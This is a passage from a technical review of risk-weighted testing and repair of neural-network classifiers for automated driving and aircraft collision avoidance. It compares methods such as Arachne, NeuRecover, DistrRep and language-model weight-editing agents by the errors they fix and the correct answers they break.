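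In practice, the tester doesn't yet know that the second image shows a pedestrian. If the network wrongly answers "pedestrian", the car only brakes needlessly. An image with 90% for empty road and 10% for pedestrian is the dangerous one, but DeepGini gives it 0.18 as well. Elkan's expected cost, which multiplies each possible mistake's cost by its probability and adds the results, separates the two. With costs of 100 for a missed pedestrian and 1 for needless braking, the "empty road" answer scores 10 and the "pedestrian" answer scores 0.1.

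Adding costs doesn't help when the network is confidently wrong. If it assigns a probability of 0.01% to a pedestrian who is really there and 99.99% to empty road, the expected cost is 0.01, and the image ranks far below the balloon. Testers would need to label some randomly chosen images to find such errors.

### Ordering tests of whole driving systems

Tests of a complete driving system are more closely tied to consequences because each one can end in a crash. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) describes an earlier method for ordering tests. From attributes such as speed, throttle and weather, the method computes how diverse and demanding the tests are, how probable a collision is, and information about the collision. It uses all four to search for collision-prone scenarios. Of these methods, it is the closest to ordering by severity, but it searches for likely collisions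 rather than the most harmful ones.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, argue that existing methods mainly rate scenarios by how close they come to a collision, and so leave many other hazards unexplored. Their method first looks for conflicts between road users, then alters those scenarios until a collision results. On the driving system Apollo, it found up to 12 distinct types of collision in one run, twice as many as the best earlier methods. Counting types is better than counting crashes because repeats of the same crash count only once, but it ignores severity, so a scraped bumper and a cyclist's death could each count as one type.

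In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a car maker to find studies on testing systems in which one network handles the whole driving task. All 16 papers they selected on testing methods describe ways to generate critical scenarios, and only one further paper was about how to argue that testing is complete. One of the 16 methods generates scenarios of varying risk, which could help fill risk tiers. Another searches for scenarios in which one version of a driving system violates rules that another version follows. The practitioners thought this could support their testing of new versions, and repaired networks need the same kind of check.

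### Repairing one type of error with Arachne

Retraining lowers the average loss over all training examples, where loss measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. If retraining corrects 60 misclassified vans and leaves every misclassified pedestrian as before, both the average loss and the accuracy improve. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NEURECOVER*, suggest that retraining tends to fix the easiest errors. In one of their experiments, retraining corrected 36% of all errors when any correction counted. When the target was misclassified cats, it corrected only 17% of them, although overall accuracy still rose by 1.2 percentage points.

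*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduces Arachne, which is designed to make more focused changes to a network. An engineer picks a few failing inputs, such as five images of cats that the network classified as dogs. Arachne adds 200 inputs that the network classifies correctly, to check whether the changes break any of those classifications.

To localise the fault, Arachne considers only the network weights that feed the output layer, because changes nearer the input are likely to affect more answers. For each network weight, it computes how fast the loss on the failing inputs changes as the network weight changes (the gradient, ∂*L*/∂*w*). It also multiplies the network weight by the signal passing through it to measure its contribution to the output (the forward impact). Arachne keeps the candidates with the largest gradients, 20 for each failing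 input, and drops any that another candidate beats on both measures. For example, a candidate with a gradient of 0.5 and an impact of 0.5 drops out if another has 0.6 and 0.7, but one with 0.9 and 0.2 stays. About five network weights usually remained.

A particle swarm search then looks for better values. Each of 100 particles is a list of trial values *x*, one for each selected network weight. In every round, each particle moves by a velocity *v*:

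$$v\leftarrow\chi\big[v+u_1(p_{\text{own}}-x)+u_2(p_{\text{all}}-x)\big],\qquad x\leftarrow x+v$$

The velocity pulls the particle towards the best values it has found, $p_{\text{own}}$, and the best values any particle has found, $p_{\text{all}}$. The random numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ vary the strength of each pull, and the constant χ keeps the particles from diverging. The search ends after 100 rounds, or after ten without an improvement. The version of Arachne in the comparison by You and colleagues uses differential evolution instead.

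Arachne scores each list of trial values by putting them into the network and running the selected inputs:

$$\text{fitness}=\frac{N_{\text{fixed}}+1}{L_{\text{failing}}+1}+\frac{N_{\text{kept}}+1}{L_{\text{correct}}+1}$$

Here $N_{\text{fixed}}$ is the number of failing inputs that are now classified correctly, $N_{\text{kept}}$ is the number of the 200 originally correct inputs that are still correct, and the *L* terms are the losses on the two groups. When the losses are near zero, correcting a failing input adds about 1 to the score, and breaking a correct one subtracts about 1. An engineer can make Arachne target one misclassification type by choosing the failing inputs, but Arachne does not rank types by risk, so a new error on a pedestrian lowers the score as much as a new error on a van.

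Sohn and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, to compare Arachne with retraining. Both methods targeted cats that a deliberately undertrained network had classified as dogs. The table gives the average number of fixes and breaks on 10,000 test images.

| True class | Fixed by Arachne | Broken by Arachne | Fixed by retraining | Broken by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
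| Cat | 89.8 | 5.7 | 200.1 | 3.9 |
| Dog | 13.2 | 50.9 | 33.2 | 92.0 |
| Car | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 79.9 |
| Horse | 0.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 89.2 |
| Six other classes | 2.6 | 35.6 | 311.0 | 187.0 |
| All classes | 106.2 | 97.8 | 549.0 | 452.0 |

Arachne mainly shifted the boundary between cats and dogs, so that the model classified a net 84 more cats and 38 fewer dogs correctly. Retraining gained more cats but also caused errors on about 80 cars and 89 horses, which were unrelated to the target. If Arachne made the same trade with pedestrians in place of cats and riders in place of dogs, it would reduce harm within those two classes as long as an error on a pedestrian counted at least 0.45 times as much as an error on a rider.

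Arachne's own check missed most of the correct answers that its repairs broke. In 80% of the runs, Arachne fixed at least one of the five failing images and broke none of the 200 correct ones, but on the test images it broke nearly as many answers as it fixed. Small losses can also build up over repeated repairs. When the researchers repaired a fully trained network one failure at a time, 15 of 20 attempts succeeded, and accuracy on new images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%.

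### Using the training history to limit breaks

Arachne localises faults from failing inputs alone, so it may select network weights that many correct answers depend on. NeuRecover, developed by Tokui and colleagues, also uses the network's training history. It compares the final network with the version one training round earlier to find the images on which the answer got worse and those on which it got better. It then selects weights that changed a lot in that round and strongly affect the worsened answers, but leaves out any that strongly affect the improved ones. The idea is that an answer the network once got right should be easy to restore, and that the changes which helped other images should stay.

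NeuRecover also scores fixes as a share of the incorrect inputs and breaks as a share of the correct ones, instead of using raw counts. Engineers can multiply the part of the score for correct inputs to penalise breaks more heavily. In general repair, where any fix counted, NeuRecover broke less than 10% of the correct answers in every experiment, while Arachne broke up to 40%. For networks initially trained for ten rounds, retraining fixed more errors than NeuRecover and reached a higher accuracy in all nine combinations of network and dataset, and it broke fewer answers in three of them.

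NeuRecover limited breaks better when the target was one kind of error. The table shows one network's results on CIFAR-10, with misclassified cats as the target. The numbers of test images are approximate, calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Cats fixed, of 339 misclassified | Answers broken, of 8,088 correct | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 16 | 40 | +0.3 |
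| Arachne | 113 | 301 | −1.0 |
| Retraining | 59 | 400 | +1.2 |

Retraining gave the best accuracy but broke by far the most answers for each cat image it fixed. NeuRecover broke about 2.5 answers per fix and Arachne about 2.7, so NeuRecover's low number of breaks in this experiment came mostly from changing fewer answers. The ratio of breaks to fixes favoured NeuRecover in five of the six targeted experiments, by more than a factor of two in two of them.

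Even breaks that leave accuracy unchanged can create extra work, because in safety work engineers may have to examine every failure and explain why it is acceptable, and each new failure requires another examination. Tokui and colleagues discussed this with practitioners from more than ten companies, who all agreed that repair should be able to target particular errors. Some of their examples concerned severity, such as misreading a stop sign, or misreading another sign as permission to go ahead. NeuRecover can target such an error, but the engineers have to decide separately that it matters more than the others.

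### Fujitsu's attempt to avoid breaks altogether

Nakagawa and colleagues used a simplified NeuRecover in the Fujitsu case, where almost no repairs met the requirement that no correct answer become wrong in either the training or the test data. Fujitsu had collected 10,186 car images for security applications. Many customers expect a neural network update, like an ordinary software update, to leave working functions unchanged. The team turned this expectation into two possible requirements. The weaker one was that overall accuracy must not fall. The stronger one was that no correct answer in the group under repair, such as partly hidden cars, may become wrong. Even the stronger requirement allows correct answers outside that group to become wrong.

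Nobody had saved the network's training history, so the simplified version compared failing images with correct ones instead. The team tried 66 settings, ten times each. The parameter α controlled how heavily the search weighted breaks. Raising it from 4 to 6 reduced the number of breaks but also the number of repairs.

Surprisingly, checking more correct images led to more breaks. The score used the share of images that stayed correct, so the penalty for a single break was α divided by the number of images checked. With α = 6, doubling the sample from 500 to 1,000 images halved the penalty from 0.012 to 0.006.

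The team also simulated a change in traffic, in which front and rear views were rare during training and became common later. Here they used a stricter rule that set the score to zero after any break in the sample. Some of the settings they found caused no breaks in the group under repair, but these made even fewer repairs than in the tests without the change. The scoring formula could have weighted each image separately, so that losing a correct answer on a high-risk image counted for more.

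### Sixteen repair methods compared

In December 2025, You and colleagues published the widest comparison so far. They listed 36 repair methods and tested 16 that they could reproduce or adapt. Six of these retrain or fine-tune the whole network, two change particular layers, and eight, including Arachne and NeuRecover, adjust selected neurons. The five test sets contained handwritten digits, faces, everyday objects in 1,000 classes, and two versions of CIFAR-10. None came from driving or flight. The researchers kept the images used for repair separate from the test images, which some earlier studies had not done, and repeated each experiment three times.

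| What the methods change | Relative change in accuracy | Errors fixed | Share of all test inputs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Particular layers | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Selected neurons | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

These are averages, and only 11 of 63 combinations of method and dataset fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy. Ten of those used methods that change the whole network. Results also got worse as networks grew. Apricot, which adjusts a network by comparing it with versions trained on parts of the data, fixed over 70% of the errors on digits but 2.6% on one version of CIFAR-10. On the 1,000-class set, it cut accuracy by more than 10%.

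The comparison also measured fairness between groups of images and robustness, which is how well a network withstands small, deliberate changes to an image. One method raised the success rate of attacks on the digit network by 23%, to 99.7%. Another worsened the fairness measure for faces by 44%. No method gave the best repairs while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and earlier correct answers. Combining the answers of the old and repaired networks reduced the side effects but, as the researchers acknowledge, did not address their cause.

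For driving and aerial systems, where robustness is a high priority, You and colleagues recommend Apricot and a retraining method called Editable Training. This advice seems risky because Editable Training broke the network's answers on about 12% of all test inputs in one dataset and cut accuracy by more than 10% on three of the other four. An engineer would need to know which answers broke before putting such a network in a vehicle. The comparison doesn't identify them, and it counted every class equally even for DistrRep, which repairs errors according to their risk.

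### How much harm a break rate can hide

The imaginary suite used to compare Systems A and B had 10,000 images, of which 200 were high-tier, 1,800 middle-tier and 8,000 low-tier. A repair with a break rate of 1.72%, the average for methods that adjust selected neurons, would break 172 answers. At weights of 100, 10 and 1, these breaks would add about 790 to the risk score if they were spread evenly across the suite, 172 if they were all low-tier, and 17,200 if they were all high-tier. Repairs with the same break rate can therefore differ in harm by a factor of 100.

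Breaks are unlikely to be spread evenly across classes. More than half of Arachne's breaks in the cat experiment were dogs, the class that the network had been confusing with cats. A repair for pedestrians classified as riders would probably concentrate its breaks on riders, who are also easily hurt. Sohn et al. and Tokui et al. published breaks by true class for a few repairs, but not the class that the repaired network assigned to each broken image. A rider misclassified as a pedestrian and a rider misclassified as empty road would look the same in those results. Most of the other experiments give only totals. They show that engineers can target a chosen error and that breaks are common, but they can't show whether a repair made a system safer.

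Recording the missing information would take little work. On a labelled test suite, testers can list every image whose answer changed, with its true class and both predictions. Comparing confusion matrices from before and after the repair is not enough, because a fix and a break of the same type cancel out. On unlabelled road images, testers can run both versions of the network and label only the images on which the two disagree, since every fix or break changes the answer. In the cat experiment, these would be the roughly 204 of 10,000 images that Arachne fixed or broke, plus any that changed from one wrong answer to another. Testers could start with the images for which a wrong new answer would do the most harm, such as one that the old network classified as a pedestrian and the repaired network classifies as empty road.

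## Controlled experiments with repair guided by risk

Adding tier weights to a repair method can change which repair an engineer chooses. System A, from the imaginary comparison, made 20 high-tier, 90 middle-tier and 90 low-tier errors on 10,000 images. Suppose there are two candidate repairs for it. Patch P fixes 60 low-tier errors and breaks 5 high-tier answers. Patch Q fixes 10 high-tier errors and breaks 40 low-tier answers. At weights of 100, 10 and 1, they change the risk score by

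$$\Delta R_P=5\cdot100-60\cdot1=+440,\qquad \Delta R_Q=40\cdot1-10\cdot100=-960$$

| Version | High, middle and low errors | Accuracy | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20, 90, 90 | 98.00% | 2,990 |
| With Patch P | 25, 90, 30 | 98.55% | 3,430 |
| With Patch Q | 10, 90, 130 | 97.70% | 2,030 |

Patch P is better on accuracy, since it adds 55 correct answers while Patch Q loses 30. Patch P would probably also rank higher under Arachne and NeuRecover, because it has more fixes and fewer breaks and both methods weight every image equally. A ban on breaks rules out both patches. Patch Q ranks higher under both the risk score and strict priority for the high tier.

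This choice doesn't require exact weights. If a low-tier error has a weight of 1 and a high-tier error a weight of *w*, Patch Q has the lower risk score when 40 − 10*w* < 5*w* − 60, or when *w* is above about 6.7. Patch Q therefore scores lower whether *w* is 10 or 1,000, but Patch P scores lower at Ferzana's mildest ratio, where *w* is 5.

### DistrRep: separate repairs, merged by risk

Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues developed DistrRep, the best-known repair method that uses risk levels, for classifiers in automated driving (*Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, 2023). They argue that earlier methods ignore differences in risk and perform poorly when fixing several types of misclassification at once. The usual approach runs one search over all the wrong answers, so it treats mistaking a car for a truck the same as mistaking a car for a pedestrian.

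DistrRep instead runs a separate repair for each critical type of misclassification, such as mistaking pedestrians for motorcycle riders. According to the March 2023 press release by Ishikawa and colleagues, each repair first uses fault localisation to find the weights most responsible for the error, then searches for a pattern of changes that corrects it. DistrRep then merges the candidate repairs into a single network, taking account of the size of each risk.

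Two of these repairs may need different values for the same network weight. The public summaries of DistrRep say that risk levels guide the merge, but do not give the rule for resolving such a conflict. The rule matters in the toy network used earlier to explain breaks, which computes 2 × (visible wheels) − 1 × (upright figure) and outputs "rider" if the result is positive. One repair lowers the weight on wheels from 2 to 1.5 to correct the output for a pedestrian pushing a bicycle (wheels 0.6, upright figure 1.0). Another raises it from 2 to 2.4 to correct the output for a rider whose bicycle is mostly hidden (wheels 0.4, upright figure 0.9).

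The pedestrian needs a value below 1.67 and the rider a value above 2.25, so no single value corrects both. The plain average of the two repairs, 1.95, corrects neither. Weighting the pedestrian's repair ten times as heavily gives 1.58, which corrects the pedestrian but not the rider. It also makes the network wrong on the half-hidden rider from the earlier example, who needs a value above 1.8. Repairs that each passed their own tests can therefore fail once merged, so the engineer has to test the merged network again.

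Li Calsi and colleagues tested DistrRep on three networks and a set of driving images, with requirements from their industrial partners. It was more effective than baselines that retrain the network and than repair methods that ignore risk. Ishikawa and colleagues also reported in the project's 2023 poster that the merged network outperformed networks repaired with one search for all errors. In December 2023, Ishikawa reported that DistrRep lowered the total risk even where existing methods had trouble making a targeted repair.

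These summaries give the direction of the results but not how far the risk score fell, what happened to accuracy, or which tiers the breaks were in. DistrRep also differs from ordinary repair both in searching separately for each error type and in using risk levels in the merge. Separate searches might account for most of the gain. Running the same merge once with equal priorities and once with the real risk levels would show how much the risk levels add.

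Much of the evidence comes from one research group. Ishikawa led the project that set up the safety benchmark with car makers, and he and Arcaini helped develop DistrRep, which the project then evaluated on that benchmark. Both also worked on the later repair methods in *Federated Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Li Calsi, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) and *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Working with car makers makes the benchmark more realistic, but a method may do well partly because its developers had the scoring rule in mind. The independent comparison by You and colleagues ignored risk levels, so it didn't test DistrRep's main claim.

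*Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) also supports the idea itself, noting that some mistakes are more serious than others, so users may want to fix one type at a time. It adds that priorities matter most when fixing one type makes another worse, as with Patches P and Q.

### AdRep: finding the fault again during repair

Most repair methods localise the fault once and then search for better values for the network weights they identified. In *Adaptive Search-based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues (2023) developed AdRep, which repeats the localisation during the repair because each change may alter which weights are responsible for the remaining errors.

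Suppose a network misclassifies five images. Three activate neuron 1 and two activate neuron 2, each with a signal of 1. With the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient for a network weight in the last layer is the neuron's signal times the error in the predicted probability, summed over the images. If that error is 0.8 on every image, the gradient is 2.4 for neuron 1 and 1.6 for neuron 2, so localisation ranks neuron 1 first. Once the search has nearly corrected the first three images, their error might be 0.1. The gradient is then 0.3 for neuron 1 but still 1.6 for neuron 2, so a method that continues to adjust neuron 1 is now working on the wrong part of the network.

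According to the project's poster, AdRep needed several intermediate searches, which indicates that the faults did shift, and it outperformed the baseline that localises once. The poster gives no figures for this comparison either.

Repeating localisation after each repair would be useful when risk-guided repair starts with the high tier and moves down, since the engineer could look for the next fault in the repaired network. But each round may change more weights, and side effects can build up, as they did when Arachne repaired errors one at a time.

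### Retraining against a chosen confusion

An engineer can also put the priorities into training. Zhong, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Group-Level Errors for DNNs Using Weighted Regularization*, compared five ways to reduce the confusion between two chosen classes. Four of them fine-tune the network. They show it more images of the two classes, give those classes more influence on the statistics in its normalisation layers, push the average internal signals of the two classes apart, or add a penalty for images that it confuses between them. With the added penalty, the loss is

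$$L=\rho\,L_{\text{all}}+(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{confused}}$$

where $L_{\text{all}}$ is the average loss on all images, $L_{\text{confused}}$ is the average loss on images of either class that the network takes for the other, and ρ sets the balance. The fifth method needs no training. When the network answers with either class, it multiplies the scores of both by a number below 1, so that another class can win.

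The researchers tested the methods on six combinations of dataset and network. The table compares some of the results with ordinary fine-tuning. "Accuracy" for people and buses is mean average precision, because a single image can contain both.

| Confused pair and network | Method | Confusion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and bus, ResNet-50 | Added penalty | 23.3% → 12.4% | 66.1% → 66.1% |
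| Girl and woman, ResNet-34 | Lower scores | 14.3% → 10.5% | 70.5% → 69.8% |
| Cat and dog, ResNet-18 | Signals pushed apart | 9.9% → 8.9% | 87.8% → 87.8% |
| Cat and dog, ResNet-18 | Weighted normalisation | 9.9% → 6.7% | 87.8% → 84.9% |

In all six combinations, at least one method significantly reduced the chosen confusion. In four, a method did so without significantly reducing accuracy, and in the other two the loss was below one percentage point. No method was best in all six. The added penalty nearly halved the confusion between people and buses but failed on cats and dogs, where training with it was unstable.

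The measure of confusion has two weaknesses for risk tiers. It averages the two directions of error, so a pedestrian mistaken for a rider counts the same as a rider mistaken for a pedestrian. In one experiment, pushing the signals apart stopped dogs from being mistaken for cats but caused more cats to be mistaken for dogs.

Confusion between two classes also falls when the network replaces one wrong answer with another. Suppose an image of a pedestrian gets scores of 0.45 for rider, 0.40 for pedestrian and 0.15 for lamp post. Multiplying the first two by 0.3 gives 0.135 and 0.12, so the network now answers "lamp post". This reduces the confusion between pedestrians and riders, but the car may now expect the pedestrian to stay still. Zhong and colleagues found that two of their methods reduced the confusion between cats and dogs but increased their confusion with other classes. To find out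 whether such a repair reduces risk, a tester has to count every type of misclassification that involves either class.

### A training loss weighted by criticality

Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, gave each pedestrian a weight of their own instead of weighting a class. They computed a criticality κ between 0 and 1 from the pedestrian's distance *d* and the earliest time *t* at which the car and the pedestrian could reach the same place:

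$$\kappa=\frac{2\kappa_c+\kappa_d}{3},\qquad \kappa_c=1-\frac{t^2}{t_{\max}^2},\qquad \kappa_d=1-\frac{d^2}{d_{\max}^2}$$

Time counts twice as much as distance because it takes speed into account. Distance is included because, in slow traffic, someone right in front of the bumper could otherwise get a low rating.

They then put κ into the focal loss, a standard loss for detectors that gives less weight to objects the network already finds easily. If *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class and α a constant, the new loss is

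$$L=-\alpha\,(1-p)^{2-\kappa}\log p$$

With κ = 0, this is the ordinary focal loss. For a pedestrian with κ = 1, the loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). That factor is 10 when the network gives the pedestrian a probability of 90%, 2 at 50%, and only 1.1 at 10%. A critical pedestrian whom the network almost completely misses therefore gets hardly any extra weight, so the effect is very different from multiplying the error by 100.

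The researchers fine-tuned two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, on nuScenes. Their critical zone contained pedestrians within 20 metres whom the car could reach in less than 1.7 seconds. The validation set had 159 such pedestrians, about 2% of its total. The table gives recall by zone and the number of critical pedestrians detected, which is calculated from the published percentages.

| Detector and loss | Critical | Potentially critical | Non-critical |
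|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ordinary | 88.1% (140) | 79.0% | 44.1% |
| RetinaNet, weighted | 90.6% (144) | 80.3% | 43.3% |
| FCOS, ordinary | 91.8% (146) | 87.9% | 64.9% |
| FCOS, weighted | 95.0% (151) | 87.8% | 64.4% |

With weighting, RetinaNet found four more pedestrians in the critical zone and FCOS found five more, while average precision over all pedestrians fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points. But these gains are small. Even if the weighted FCOS missed nobody whom the ordinary version had found, chance alone would produce a five-to-none split, in either direction, about once in 16 tries. The evidence is weaker still if some of the 159 pedestrians are the same person in successive frames.

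Lyssenko and colleagues also changed the exponent from 2 to 1 for every object. RetinaNet then found 143 critical pedestrians, one fewer than with the weighted loss, so weighting by criticality added very little for that detector. FCOS found only 132, which is stronger evidence for weighting individual pedestrians. For both detectors, weighting by distance alone worked as well as the full formula in the critical zone. Using distance alone would make the method easier to apply, since distance is much simpler to measure than every position a pedestrian could reach.

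The loss covers misses only. The researchers had no criticality for false detections and left these to future work.

### Too few dangerous errors to learn from

A small high tier makes both testing and repair harder. System A made only 20 high-tier errors. An engineer who gives all 20 to a repair method has none left to check whether the repair works on new images. Splitting them in half leaves ten for the check. If the repair fixes six of those ten, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

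Large risk weights make overfitting more likely. At 100 to 1, a search improves the risk score whenever it fixes one high-tier image and breaks fewer than 100 low-tier ones. It will accept such a change even if the high-tier image has a wrong label, or is so unusual that the fix helps with no other pedestrian. The score then improves on the images used for repair, but on new images the change only adds errors.

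To avoid this, the engineer needs more examples of the same failure, such as other people pushing other bicycles in different light. All images from one drive should go to either the repair or the test. It also helps to run the repair several times with different random choices and compare the high-tier errors that remain.

### Combining networks instead of changing one

Instead of repairing a network, engineers can combine several unmodified networks in an ensemble and use risk to choose which ones to include. Suppose networks X and Y each miss the same four pedestrians in a test suite, while network Z misses eight others. If the car brakes whenever either network in a pair reports a pedestrian, X and Y together still miss four pedestrians, but X and Z together miss none, even though Z is the worst of the three on its own.

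So the engineer should choose networks by the weighted errors of the whole combination, not by each network's separate score. A combination needs at least twice the computation of a single network and probably causes more needless braking, since a false alarm from either network is enough to trigger braking. Choosing the best combination on a small high tier also brings back the problem of overfitting, because with hundreds of possible combinations, one may miss no pedestrians in the suite by luck.

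### Multi-objective repair in 2026

Recent repair methods treat the removal of a defect and the preservation of other behaviour as separate goals. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, require a repaired network *f′* to satisfy two conditions:

$$V(f')\le\tau,\qquad \text{Accuracy}(f')\ge\text{Accuracy}(f)-\varepsilon$$

*V* measures the defect, τ is the highest value of *V* the engineer will tolerate, and ε is the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. The repair method, SHARPEN, finds the neurons responsible for the defect by approximating Shapley values, which divide a result among its contributors according to what each adds. It then searches for new weights with an algorithm that learns which weights should change together.

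SHARPEN scored up to 10.56% higher than earlier methods at removing backdoors (hidden triggers planted by an attacker), 5.78% higher at resisting small malicious changes to images, and 11.82% higher at reducing unfairness. The score combines the success of the repair with the accuracy kept. Accuracy typically fell by less than 2%.

That limit could still permit a dangerous repair. On the 10,000-image suite, a fall of two percentage points is a net loss of 200 correct answers, which equals the number of images in the whole high tier. Replacing the second condition with a separate one for each tier would prevent this without changing the search. The localisation is harder to transfer because, in the backdoor experiments, SHARPEN compares the faulty network with a clean one. An engineer whose network confuses pedestrians with riders usually has no clean version.

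Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Repair With Shapley-Guided Search*, also use Shapley values, but their method, NSRepair, treats repair as a problem with several objectives. They compared it with seven specialised methods on four repair tasks, using datasets that included German traffic signs.

A search with several objectives can return a set of repairs in which none is at least as good as another on every objective and better on at least one. If the objectives are to minimise high-tier errors and total errors, the set includes System A (20 high-tier errors, 200 in total), Patch P (25 and 145) and Patch Q (10 and 230). The search doesn't need weights to find them, but someone still has to choose which one to install, and they can compare both error counts before choosing. If the objectives are to fix the defect and keep accuracy, as in most of this work, the set won't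 show which tier has more errors as a result of the repair.

### Language-model agents that edit network weights

In autumn 2026, several groups tested whether general-purpose language models can repair other networks by editing their weights directly, which is known as weight-space programming. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, built a benchmark for image classifiers. Depending on the task, the language model has to stop a network from confusing two classes, correct its errors on a subgroup such as sketches of one class, or move a concept to a different class.

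For each fix, the agent gets eight examples of the error and 64 reference images on which the network's answers should stay the same. It never sees the images, only how the network responds to them. It can run the network 20 times, read its weights 30 times and make eight edits, but cannot train it. Ropinski and Kranz set these limits partly to prevent overfitting to the few examples. They score the edited network on new images. The table shows Claude Opus 5.5's results on ordinary networks, with changes in accuracy in percentage points.

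| Task and network | Targeted errors fixed | Other correct answers broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 61% | 1.4% | −0.8 |
| Confusion, CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 62% | 0.4% | −0.2 |
| Confusion, Entity-30, ResNet-50 | 45% | 1.4% | −1.0 |
| Subgroup, PACS, ResNet-18 | 78% | 5.7% | −3.4 |
| Subgroup, PACS, vision transformer | 88% | 7.0% | −4.1 |

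Averaged over all tasks, edits by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lowered the network's accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Fixing a confusion lowered it by much less than this average, and fixing a subgroup lowered it by about the average. The first edit made most of the repair but also caused most of the accuracy loss, part of which later edits recovered.

Ropinski and Kranz also used a training method that rehearses such edits. It raised the average net score (the share of targeted errors fixed minus the share of other correct answers broken) from 0.63 to 0.74 for Astra and from 0.60 to 0.72 for Opus. With this training, Opus fixed 77% of the targeted errors on the Entity-30 confusions, up from 45%, but broke 3.2% of the other correct answers, up from 1.4%.

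The net score subtracts the share of correct answers broken from the share of errors fixed, and these two groups can differ greatly in size. At the rates in the first row of the table, an edit to System A would fix about 12 of its 20 high-tier errors and break about 137 of its 9,800 correct answers. The net score would be a respectable 0.60, although accuracy would fall by 1.25 percentage points. With a weight of 100 for high-tier errors, the fixes alone would improve the risk score by 1,200 points. The net improvement would be 1,063 points if all the breaks were low-tier, but if 11 of the 137 were high-tier, the risk score would get slightly worse.

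An engineer could guide the agent by risk simply by choosing its reference images. A random sample of 64 images from the example suite would contain only one or two from the high tier, so the agent would have almost no warning if an edit made the model misclassify pedestrians. The engineer could instead fill most of the reference set with images of pedestrians and riders that the model already classifies correctly, and tell the agent which new errors matter most.

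Agents do much less damage when the fault has an exact remedy. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, planted faults that can occur when engineers move a vision network to a new system, such as colour channels in the wrong order. Without being told the kind of fault, an Opus 5.5 agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty networks and edited none of the 21 healthy ones. No edit lowered the score by more than 0.03 points. The agent did only slightly better than a script written afterwards on known kinds of fault in networks that segment images or detect objects, repairing 33 of 48 networks to the script's 30. Its advantage was larger on five new fault types, where it repaired 15 of 15 networks and the script repaired 4. A learned confusion between pedestrians and riders has no exact remedy, so the low rate of damage may not carry over to repairs of that kind.

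### Counting breaks by their consequences

A medical study shows how to report the damage a repair causes according to its consequences. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained small networks to decide whether a request for radiotherapy planning can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. Sending a request to automated planning when it needs a physicist is a missed escalation. The opposite error, an unneeded escalation, mainly wastes the physicist's time. The researchers planted flaws in 18 networks and asked Opus 5.5 to find and repair them using only the network weights and the written protocol.

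The model identified and repaired the flaw in 16 of the 18 networks, typically by changing three of 433 parameters. In 14 of the 16, the repair broke no correct decision among about 420,000 test requests. The other two repairs turned 2 and 18 correct decisions into unneeded escalations. In one of the remaining networks, the model misdiagnosed the flaw and changed a single parameter, which turned 1,181 correct decisions into missed escalations.

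If a missed escalation has a weight of 100 and an unneeded one a weight of 1, the worst successful repair added 18 points of harm and the failed edit added 118,100. The failed edit caused about 66 times as many breaks and more than 6,500 times as much harm. A driving test could separate missed pedestrians from needless braking in the same way.

Ordinary fine-tuning was a strong baseline. With the networks' original training schedule, it repaired all 18 networks in about three seconds each and broke a median of 3 correct decisions per network, and at most 114. But it changed nearly every parameter, so nobody could check the repair by reading it. These networks are tiny compared with a car's vision network, and their protocol defined the correct answer to any request the researchers could invent. People would have to label street images because no such protocol exists for them.

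Some of the model's repairs failed when the researchers ran the networks with 16-bit numbers, which many systems use for speed. This format can't hold values above 65,504, and the model had written weights of 100,000 or more. In most of these cases, the network's output became undefined and every request went to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist. The same repairs had passed every test at higher precision, so an engineer has to repeat the count for each tier in the number format the vehicle will use.

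## Aerial systems: evidence from proofs and simulation

As with the radiotherapy decisions, a written policy for aircraft collision avoidance gives the intended answer to any case that researchers invent. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, stored its policy in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained neural networks that imitate the table and take up about 2.4 megabytes.

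These networks take seven values as input, rather than images: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. They score five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). A later version has 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and vertical timing, so each network needs only the other five inputs.

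### Agreement with the table

Julian and colleagues trained the networks with unequal penalties to preserve the ranking of the advisories. With ordinary squared error, a network could estimate every score closely and still put the wrong advisory first, because the top two scores are often nearly equal. They therefore increased the penalty for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating any other. The increase was four times larger for the best advisory because there are four others to balance it. For turning advisories, this raised agreement with the table from 72–74% to 90–94%. The training accounted for harm only through the table, whose scores come from an optimisation that trades off collisions against needless alerts.

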